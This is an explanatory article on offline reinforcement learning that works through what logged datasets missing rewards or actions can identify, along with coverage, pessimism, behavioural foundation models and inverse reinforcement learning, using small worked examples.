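# Offline learning with missing rewards and missing actions: what a fixed dataset can and cannot identify

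## What a logged dataset contains and what can be identified from it

Offline learning is the problem of choosing actions well from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of actions. The field's best-known successes, such as the programs that beat Go champions, came from systems that could play as many practice games as they needed. A hospital cannot practise on its patients, and a car company cannot test a possibly unsafe controller on the road. But hospitals have records of treatments and their results, car companies have hours of logged human driving, and websites have clicks on past recommendations. Offline methods try to learn a better way of acting from such logs alone.

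Logs are often incomplete. A clinic may record every treatment but not how the patient felt afterwards, and a video of someone playing a game shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed. More data of the same kind will close some of these gaps but not others, however much we collect.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$ and an agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a numerical reward $r$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded run, with its states and whatever actions and rewards the log contains.

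The return of a trajectory is the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. Many papers instead fix a number of steps $H$, called the horizon, and add up the rewards without discounting. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent that knows $Q^*$, the Q-function of the best policy, can act optimally without any other information by choosing the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state.

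The behaviour policy is the rule the recorded agent used to choose its actions, and it is usually unknown to the learner. The target policy is the one the learner is meant to evaluate or find. Off-policy evaluation is estimating the value of a target policy from data that a different policy produced.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to judge the recorded actions, so it can produce a better policy than the one in the log. Imitation learning copies the recorded actions as if they were correct. It needs no rewards, but a good copy performs only about as well as the original. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, place the two at opposite ends of a range of datasets. Imitation suits data from an expert, and its shortfall from the expert's performance can shrink like $1/N$ in the number of samples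 $N$. Conventional offline methods suit data that contain every action in every state, and their shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about twice as much data for imitation and four times as much for conventional offline methods. Most real logs fall somewhere between these extremes, and the learner may not know where.

### Four kinds of record

Most methods split trajectories into single steps. A complete step contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The other kinds of record lack one or two of these.

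| Kind of record | Each step holds | What the frequencies give directly | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | (s, a, r, s') | The behaviour policy, and the effect and reward of each action it took | Anything about actions it never took |
| Reward-free | (s, a, s') | The behaviour policy, and the effect of each action it took | What any outcome is worth |
| Action-free with rewards | (s, r, s') | How states follow one another under the behaviour policy, and what that earns | Which action led to which outcome |
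| States only | (s, s') | How states follow one another under the behaviour policy | Both the worth of outcomes and the actions behind them |

Papers often use "unlabelled" for data without rewards, but some use it for data without actions. The terms "reward-free" and "action-free" avoid this ambiguity.

Real datasets also include rewards for some trajectories but not others, and it matters why the rewards are missing. Rewards are missing at random when the chance of a reward being missing depends only on logged information, such as the state and the action. They are missing not at random when that chance also depends on the missing reward itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) describes such a case, in which patients with worsening symptoms skip the questionnaire that would have recorded those symptoms.

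### A two-action example

A small decision problem shows what each column contributes. In state $s$ the agent can take action L or action R. Action L leads to state $x$ with probability 0.9, and action R does so with probability 0.2; otherwise the next state is $y$. Reaching $x$ gives a reward of 1, reaching $y$ gives a reward of 0, and the run ends in either state. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so a run reaches $x$ with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$.

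Apart from chance variation, a thousand complete records will contain 450 runs in which L led to $x$, 50 in which L led to $y$, 100 in which R led to $x$ and 400 in which R led to $y$. Dividing the number of runs that led to $x$ by the total for each action gives $Q(s,L) = 450/500 = 0.9$ and $Q(s,R) = 100/500 = 0.2$. The best policy always takes L and has an expected reward of 0.9, while the behaviour policy and an exact imitation of it both have an expected reward of 0.55.

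Importance sampling is a second way to get the same numbers. It weights each record by the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action. For the policy "always L", the weight is $1/0.5 = 2$ on records of L and 0 on records of R, so the weighted average reward is $0.45 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.9$, as before. Both methods need the action column, the first to sort the records and the second to weight them.

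### The test for identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the recorded data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, one can find two possible worlds that produce the same distribution of data but differ in that quantity. For a learner that has to act, this matters most when the two worlds require different policies. No algorithm can then do well in both, because its data has the same distribution in both.

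The example fails this test once the action column is removed. The data then show only that $x$ follows 55% of the time, which would also be true if L and R had swapped effects. Schur (2026) proves in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* that such ambiguity is general when the recordings come from a single behaviour policy.

Even the complete records pass the test only if we assume that the log omits nothing that influenced both the agent's choices and their outcomes. Suppose the recorded agent could see a condition that the log omits. The condition is good half the time and bad half the time, and the agent took L when it was good and R when it was bad. In good conditions, L leads to $x$ with probability 0.9 and R always does. In bad conditions, L never leads to $x$ and R does with probability 0.2. The log from this world matches the original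 exactly, because half the records show L, with $x$ following 90% of the time, and half show R, with $x$ following 20% of the time. But a learner that cannot see the condition would earn $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$ from always taking L and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ from always taking R, so R is the better action here, although L was better in the original world with the same log.

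So "complete" has to mean that the state column includes everything that influenced both the recorded action and what followed. Statisticians call this condition sequential ignorability, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) describes it as the canonical assumption of offline evaluation. It justifies the importance-sampling calculation above. Most offline reinforcement learning theory builds it in by assuming that the recorded actions come from a policy that depends only on the recorded state.

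Under the test, the data can identify the better action without identifying its value. This happens when the worlds consistent with the data differ in how much L earns, but L is the better action in all of them. Several methods for incomplete data rely on this.

### Coverage

If the behaviour policy never takes an action in a state, that action's value there cannot be identified from the log, even if the log has all four columns and there are no hidden influences. For example, if the policy always took L, R could lead to $x$ with probability 0.2 or with probability 1. The log would be the same in both cases because R is never recorded, yet the best action is L in one case and R in the other.

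Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would reach. When the behaviour policy never takes an action that the target policy would take in some situation, the failure of coverage is also a failure of identification. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the target policy's value into two parts. The data identify the part that comes from situations where the behaviour policy sometimes took the action in question, but not the part from situations where it never did. The second part is partially identified, meaning that the data do not fix it but assumptions confine it to an interval.

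If the only assumption is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a target policy that takes L and R equally often has value $0.45 + 0.5q$, where $q$ is the unknown value of R. This gives a wide range, from 0.45 to 0.95. Khan and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that expected outcomes vary smoothly between similar situations. Suppose R has plenty of records in a neighbouring state at distance 0.1, where its average reward is 0.2, and that the expected reward can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then $q$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and the mixed policy's value lies between 0.45 and 0.65. L, with a value of 0.9, is then certainly the better action, although the exact value of R remains unknown. This conclusion depends on the smoothness assumption, which no amount of data from $s$ under the old behaviour policy could check. An analyst can, however, vary the permitted rate of change to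 see when the conclusion fails. In this case, L remains certainly better until the rate reaches 7.

Poor coverage and a missing column both leave quantities unidentified, but they need different remedies. If the behaviour policy never took R, data from a policy that sometimes takes it would solve the problem, with no change to the record format. A more varied policy is not enough by itself when the log has no action column. In the example, each action was taken in half of the runs, so coverage was perfect, but the data still became ambiguous when the actions were removed from the log.

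Between full coverage and none there is a scale, and the usual measure on it is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain that pair:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the (discounted) share of time policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that pair. In the example, "always L" has $C^\pi = 1/0.5 = 2$ at the decision in $s$. The coefficient would be 100 if the behaviour policy had taken L only 1% of the time, and infinite if it had never taken L. A coefficient of 1 for the best policy means the data came from that policy, which is the pure imitation case.

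All-policy coverage requires a bound on $C^\pi$ for every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage requires one only for a single good policy, typically the optimal one, whose coefficient is written $C^*$. A log in which the agent took L 99% of the time covers "always L" almost perfectly, with a coefficient of about 1.01, but its all-policy coefficient is 100 because the agent took R only 1% of the time. The gap can become much larger over many steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere new. With two actions and 20 steps there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, different paths, and no dataset can give every one of them more than a millionth of its records. No data collector can then make the all-policy coefficient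 small, but single-policy coverage only requires the log to contain one good path reasonably often.

When $C^*$ is infinite, a learner loses any guarantee of coming close to the optimal policy, but it can sometimes still improve on the behaviour policy. If the example had a third action that always leads to $x$ and that the behaviour policy never took, the optimal policy would be uncovered and $C^*$ would be infinite. A learner with the same log could still improve from 0.55 to 0.9 by always taking L. More generally, Jiang and Xie state that a suitable method can compete with any policy that the data cover, whether or not that policy is optimal. Two recent surveys therefore overstate what follows from an infinite $C^*$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no algorithm can then guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement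 Learning* (2026) calls improvement impossible without further assumptions.

### Sample size

Identification is about what could be determined with unlimited data. Even when a quantity is identifiable and the log has good coverage, estimating it accurately can take more data than anyone will ever collect.

Jiang and Xie show this with an example that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks actions at random for $H$ steps, and the target policy is deterministic. Importance sampling over whole trajectories multiplies one ratio per step, so a trajectory gets a nonzero weight, $2^H$, only if every action matches the target policy's. At 20 steps, that is about one trajectory in a million. The estimate is right on average and would become exact with unlimited data. A method that instead estimates each action's average reward in the one state, then adds up the estimates for the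 target policy's actions, can use about half of the recorded steps and needs only a modest amount of data. Both methods identify the target policy's value in the limit of unlimited data, and Jiang and Xie warn that checking only for identification in this limit hides the exponential factor.

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient $C^*$. For worlds with a finite number of states $|S|$ and horizon $H$, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that coming within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $|S| H^2 C^* / \epsilon^2$ samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* treats an estimated coefficient under 30 as reasonable and one over 100 as inadequate for improving a policy. These cut-offs can only be rules of thumb, because the size of the dataset also matters. An action that makes up 1% of a million records still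 appears ten thousand times, which is ample for a single choice like the one between L and R.

### Pessimism

Thin coverage is dangerous mainly because a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward may pick one that was rarely tried and did well by luck. Suppose the log holds 998 records of L and 2 of R, and both records of R happened to lead to $x$, which happens one time in 25. The average reward is then about 0.9 for L and exactly 1 for R, so the learner picks R, whose expected reward is only 0.2. More actions make this worse, since among many rarely tried actions, one will probably have a high average by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting loss need not shrink as the log grows. For any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up about 90% of the data and the highest-average rule still loses close to 0.3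 in expectation.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means valuing a policy by a lower estimate that falls where data are scarce. For a single choice among a set of actions $A$, with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from each action's average reward the penalty

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ and $\delta$ sets how often the learner will tolerate the bounds being wrong. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.05 for the 998 records of L and about 1.05 for the 2 records of R. The scores become 0.85 for L and −0.05 for R, and the learner takes L. In the balanced log of 500 records each, both penalties are about 0.07 and the order of the actions does not change.

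The guarantee behind this takes two steps. Write $m(a)$ for the true mean reward of an action, $m^-(a)$ for its penalised score, $\hat a$ for the action with the highest score and $a^*$ for the best action. If every score lies below the true mean, then

$$m(a^*) - m(\hat a) \;\le\; m(a^*) - m^-(\hat a) \;\le\; m(a^*) - m^-(a^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $m^-(\hat a)$ lies below $m(\hat a)$, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underrates the best action. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about the other actions, so pessimism needs only single-policy coverage instead of all-policy coverage. The same argument works with any other well-recorded action in place of $a^*$.

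For problems with many steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes a pessimistic method that works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates an action's value as the estimated reward plus the estimated value of what follows, minus a penalty that grows with the uncertainty at that state and action. The penalties add up across steps, so a plan that passes through poorly recorded states and actions gets a low value even if it leads to a state with a high estimated reward.

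Pessimism adds no information. If R always led to $x$ but the log did not contain R, a pessimistic learner would take L forever. Pessimism is also not always the best use of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best action makes up more than half of the records, picking the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the number of records, while the penalised rule's error falls as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. When the best action makes up less than half, picking the most frequent action fails completely and the penalised rule keeps its guarantee. No single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases.

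### Where the theory stands for complete records

When there are few enough states and actions to list, the question of how many samples are needed is largely settled. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits Li and colleagues with a pessimistic method that matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

Most problems of interest have far too many states to count, so the learner has to generalise by choosing a Q-function from some class, such as linear functions of given features or neural networks. Jiang and Xie recount a classic result about fitted Q-evaluation, a method that repeatedly fits a function to "reward plus the current estimate of what follows". It can diverge even with infinite data, exact computation and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q-function, because the intermediate targets may fall outside the class. The usual fix is to assume Bellman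 completeness, meaning that one such update of any function in the class gives another function in the class, but enlarging the class can break this assumption. If the class is wrong, pessimism does not help, because the error does not show up as uncertainty.

Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage when completeness holds and the function class contains the Q-function of every candidate policy. Many practical methods, however, model only $Q^*$. For this setting, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) resolves an open question by showing that coverage of the best policy, a class that contains $Q^*$, and Bellman completeness are not together sufficient for efficient learning.

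In the counterexample from Liu and colleagues, the learner first chooses between two actions, one leading to a large group of states A and the other to a large group B. Every state in both groups has the same optimal value. In B, the data include the action that earns this value, but in A it is one of two actions that the behaviour policy never took, and the learner cannot know which. The safe choice is the action that leads to B, but $Q^*$ does not reveal which action that is, because it is the same in both groups. If the log consists of single steps, the learner must either detect a small difference $\Delta$ in the first reward, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or collect on the order of the square root of the number of states, enough to see the same intermediate state once as a destination and once as a starting point. Unlimited data would identify the safe action, and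 the best policy has a concentrability coefficient of at most 2, yet the sample size needed is still prohibitive. Logging whole trajectories helps in this small construction, but not in a longer one. Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and deciding robustly under the remaining uncertainty are separate difficulties, and that each needs its own conditions.

The positive results of the past year or so require more of the data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that whole trajectories, rather than separate steps, are enough to evaluate a policy efficiently when the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features and the data cover all policies. Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, studies how to find a good policy under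 similar assumptions. Earlier work had shown that a reasonable number of trajectories suffices but had left open whether a fast algorithm exists. Zheng gives one that runs a single regression for each step of the horizon and needs a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the best possible rate. This is consistent with the negative result because Zheng assumes all-policy coverage and a linear Q-function for every policy. The algorithm needs the logged rewards but not the behaviour policy's probabilities. It builds its regression targets by adding up the rewards along the rest of each trajectory, so a trajectory with no recorded rewards yields no targets.

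## Learning when no rewards are recorded

If we delete the rewards from the two-action log, the records still show what L and R do, but not which is better. If the recorded agent chose by coin flip, a world in which $y$ has reward 1 and $x$ has reward 0 would produce the same log, and in that world R is the better action. The missing information has to come either from a person who states the reward later or from an assumption that the recorded agent was good at its task.

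### Policies for a reward that arrives later

Once someone specifies a reward, the transition frequencies are enough to compare the actions. For any payments $r(x)$ and $r(y)$, the example gives

$$Q(s,L) = 0.9\,r(x) + 0.1\,r(y), \qquad Q(s,R) = 0.2\,r(x) + 0.8\,r(y)$$

so L is better exactly when $r(x) > r(y)$.

Coverage is harder to guarantee without recorded rewards. A log in which the agent nearly always took L covers the best policy well if the later reward favours $x$, but badly if it favours $y$. Whoever collects the data does not know the reward in advance, so a dataset meant to serve every reward needs close to all-policy coverage.

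The simplest way to learn from data without rewards is goal relabelling. The learner takes a recorded trajectory, picks a state that the agent reached later in it, and treats that state as the goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 elsewhere. Every trajectory then becomes an example of reaching some goal. The learner trains a policy that takes the goal as an input, so the user can specify the goal later. This only works for tasks of the form "reach this state". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that goal-conditioned methods have no principled way to handle dense rewards, which are nonzero at most steps, such as a reward for a robot's walking speed.

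Successor measures can handle any reward. The successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair $(s',a')$ by an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. It involves no rewards, and a weighted sum turns it into a Q-function for whichever reward arrives:

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

The difficulty is that $M^\pi$ describes one policy, while the best policy depends on a reward that nobody knows yet. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, therefore train a whole family of policies $\pi_z$ at once, indexed by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. They fit two networks, a forward one $F$ and a backward one $B$, so that for every $z$

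$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\mu(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

where $\mu$ is again the share of the data with each pair. When a reward arrives, the user averages $r(s',a')B(s',a')$ over the log to get a vector $z_r$. Substituting into the sum above shows that the Q-function of policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is exactly the quantity that $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-function, and that makes it optimal. Researchers call such methods zero-shot, because a new reward requires no further training, and the trained systems behavioural foundation models.

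The equations hold only approximately in practice. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the product $F^\top B$ is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average, the policy's value is within $3\epsilon \max|r|/(1-\gamma)$ of the best, which is $300\,\epsilon\max|r|$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. They also show that an exact solution exists when $d$ is large enough, but their experiments used a $d$ of about 100, which loses any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with $B$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, and that with a smaller $d$ the predicted optimal Q-values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. The paper also finds no guarantee that training converges, because $F$ defines the policies and the policies define what $F$ should predict. Its alternative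 method learns the representation for the behaviour policy alone and then takes a single greedy improvement step. This method has no guarantee of optimality, but it performed 24% better on average across ten benchmark domains.

The limit also applies to related methods. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) state that behavioral foundation models produce near-optimal policies only for rewards that are linear combinations of their state features. They also found that predicting the next state in compressed form while keeping the features diverse can match or beat more elaborate training objectives.

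Someone also has to supply the reward in a usable form. The usual procedure, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, fits $z$ by least squares to a set of states labeled with rewards. No such set exists if the reward is available only through a user's reactions. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that the agent must then gather rewards by acting, so this stage is no longer offline. Least squares can also choose a poor $z$, since the $z$ that best reconstructs the reward may not give the best policy. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that also accounts for changes in which states the policy visits, and reports gains on 18 of 20 tasks in one benchmark and 42 of 45 in another.

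### Planning compared with trained policies

A learner can also fit a model of the dynamics and plan with it once the task is given, instead of training policies in advance. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, PLDM, that does this. An encoder network compresses each observation into a vector, and a predictor network uses this vector and an action to predict the next vector. Given a goal, the planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted vectors stay closest to the goal's vector. It then carries out the first action and searches again.

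Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five other methods on 23 reward-free datasets from simple navigation tasks. In the main task, a dot starts in one of two rooms connected by a door and has 200 steps to reach a random target in the other room. The table gives success rates after training on 3 million steps. About 35% of trajectories in the good data pass through the door, compared with none in the other dataset.

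| Method | What it learns | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCBC | To copy the actions that led to a relabelled goal | 86% | 8% |
| CRL | Which goals are reachable from which states | 89% | 15% |
| GCIQL | A Q-function for relabelled goals | 94% | 22% |
| HIQL | The same in two levels, with subgoals | 96% | 26% |
| HILP (zero-shot) | A map of states on which distance means number of steps | 100% | 100% |
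| PLDM (planning) | The dynamics | 80% | 34% |

The four goal-conditioned methods did well with good data and mostly failed when the data contained no door crossings. Sobal and colleagues attribute the failures to relabelling, which takes the goal from the same trajectory as the starting state, so the policy never trains on a goal in the other room. Cutting the trajectories to 16 steps, when the longest trips take about 90, caused the same kind of failure. HILP learns to move in any given direction on its map, and short trajectories are enough to teach it that.

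HILP scored perfectly even though the data did not identify a way through the door. No recorded step crosses the doorway, so the log would be the same if an invisible barrier blocked it, and every successful policy has an infinite concentrability coefficient. HILP succeeded because its networks treated the doorway like open floor, which happened to be correct. PLDM's lead over HIQL in that column is uncertain because HIQL's 26% has a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs.

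The advantages of planning were clearer in other tests. PLDM succeeded almost half the time with only a few thousand steps of data. Flipping the sign of its planning objective let it flee a pursuer, which it did better than HILP. After training on as few as five maze layouts, it was the only method that reliably solved new ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that behavioural foundation models adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail across environments. However, planning requires more computation, and evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating the other methods. Sobal and colleagues tested only a point moving in a plane and did not include forward-backward representations.

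### What good behaviour reveals about the reward

Often nobody can write the reward down, and the only evidence about it is the recorded agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that this agent, the expert, acted optimally or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would explain its behaviour. More than one reward always does. For example, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

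More informative rewards are ambiguous too. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

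The new reward can look very different from the old one. Suppose an agent walks from A to B and then to a goal, where it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The return from A is 0.9. If $\Phi(B) = 5$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere, the new reward is 4.5 for entering B from A and $-4$ for reaching the goal, but the return from A is still $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$. Staying in B forever is still worse than going to the goal, because each step spent there now gives $-0.5$ and the return from A is 0, as it was before. An observer could not tell from optimal behaviour whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal or for entering B.

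Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding potential terms and rescaling by a positive constant are the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. The reward is more ambiguous within a single environment, because it only has to rank the expert's actions above the alternatives available there.

An expert that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more, because the frequency of those actions shows how much worse they are. The usual model is the entropy-regularised expert, which receives a bonus for randomising, with weight $\lambda > 0$. Its policy is $\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$, where $Q$ and $V$ include the future bonuses. Taking logarithms and substituting $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')]$ gives

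$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma E[V(s')]$$

Unlimited data reveal $\pi$ and the dynamics, so if $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are known, only $V$ is unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the behaviour does not restrict $V$, because any function of the state is the value function of some reward that fits the behaviour exactly. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state.

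Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, L always leads to $x$, R always leads to $y$, and the agent then stays where it is for ever. The expert takes L 80% of the time. Since $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$,

$$r(s,L) - r(s,R) = 1.39 - 0.9\,\big(V(x) - V(y)\big)$$

Both of the following explanations fit the log perfectly. If $x$ and $y$ are equally valuable, L's immediate reward must be 1.39 higher than R's. If $x$ is worth 3 more than $y$, L's immediate reward must be 1.31 lower than R's, and the expert accepts this loss for the sake of later reward.

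### Separating present rewards from future ones

As Cao and colleagues explain, the ambiguity arises because $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of the future. Data from a second expert with the same rewards but a different discount factor can separate the two. Suppose this expert has $\gamma = 0.5$ and takes L and R equally often in $s$, and that both experts choose evenly in $x$ and $y$. Let $d$ be the immediate reward for L minus that for R, and $D$ the reward per step in $x$ minus that in $y$. The log-odds of choosing L are $d + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}D$, so the two experts give the equations $d + 9D = 1.39$ and $d + D = 0$. Solving them gives $D \approx 0.17$ and $d \approx -0.17$, so L has a slightly lower immediate reward than R, but $x$ gives a slightly higher reward than $y$ at every later step.

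Cao and colleagues prove a general version. The behavior of two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments with different dynamics, determines the reward up to an added constant if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This condition concerns a system of linear equations, and it usually holds when actions affect the next state in varied enough ways. The small example does not quite satisfy it, because the agent passes through $s$ exactly once whatever it does. Adding the same amount to both rewards in $s$ therefore has no observable effect.

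Identification can also hold in principle but be useless in practice. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, its log-odds would be $d + 8.09D$. The two equations would be nearly the same, so an error in the estimated action frequencies would distort $D$ almost nine times as much as it would with a discount factor of 0.5.

A second expert is sometimes unnecessary when the task has a fixed horizon. Choices near the end depend mostly on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that one expert's behaviour over a fixed horizon can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time, the terminal reward is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through all the states.

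### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguous reward is good enough depends on its use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers a data source sufficient for a use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. The policy of an optimal or entropy-regularised expert is sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted, because all the rewards that fit the expert's policy give the same optimal actions there.

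Predicting behaviour in a changed environment fails this test. In the last example, suppose someone swaps the effects of L and R, so that L leads to $y$ and R to $x$. Under the explanation in which L's reward is 1.39 higher than R's, the expert will still take L 80% of the time. Under the explanation in which $x$ is worth 3 more than $y$, it will take L about 2% of the time.

The reward is more ambiguous when it may depend on the next state, because behaviour then reveals only its average over next states. In the original two-action problem, L could give a reward of 1 for reaching $x$ and 0 for reaching $y$, or 0 for $x$ and 9 for $y$. Both average 0.9, but if the environment changed so that $x$ and $y$ were equally likely after L, the averages would be 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained for every state and action whose dynamics differ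 between the two environments. This result no longer holds if the reward depends only on the state and action, although the ambiguity in $V$ remains.

Changing how the agent weighs future rewards causes a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour under one discount function generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to compute the right policy under another. For instance, observing a person with hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, is not enough to reliably work out what a consistent planner with the same tastes would do.

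Other kinds of data can remove ambiguity that demonstrations leave. Skalse and colleagues show that a judge's comparisons of pairs of trajectory fragments reveal the reward of every possible transition if the judge errs more often when the fragments' returns are close. This requires unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the errors. Comparisons from a judge who never errs reveal less, because they show which fragment is better but not by how much.

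### Inferring a reward from a fixed log

These results assume that we know what every action does, including the ones the expert avoided, but a fixed log may not show this. For example, the earlier log in which the agent always took L is consistent with both a world where R leads to $x$ 20% of the time and one where R always leads to $x$. A reward of 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$ explains the choice of L in the first world but not in the second, where the expected reward is 1 for R and only 0.9 for L.

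Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that under such partial coverage the set of fitting rewards is not learnable, even with unlimited data. They bound it between two learnable sets, which are the tightest bounds the data allow. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The reward in the example is in the outer set but not the inner one. The two sets coincide if the data cover every action in every state.

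With expert-only logs, the example's reward would enter the inner set only after adding a bonus of at least 0.1 for choosing L, which makes L optimal even if R always leads to $x$. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, with data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Such a reward comes close to an instruction to copy the expert, and it cannot represent an expert who gave up immediate reward for a later gain. A second dataset from a more exploratory policy can fix this by showing what the other actions do.

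With finite data, the PIRLO algorithm applies pessimism to both sets by removing doubtful rewards from the inner set and adding doubtful ones to the outer set, so that with high probability the true set lies between them. An analyst can then test a proposed reward and find that it fits, that it does not fit, or that the data are insufficient to tell.

### Copying the behaviour instead

Behaviour cloning does not use rewards. It uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state. The log identifies the behaviour policy in the states the recorded agent visited, so ambiguity about the rewards does not affect what is learned there.

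More data make a cloned policy a closer copy of the original, but even an exact copy performs no better than the original. Cloning also tends to fail in states far from the training data, where it has no examples to copy, and it provides no way to identify which parts of a mixed log are worth copying.

### Demonstrations plus data of unknown quality

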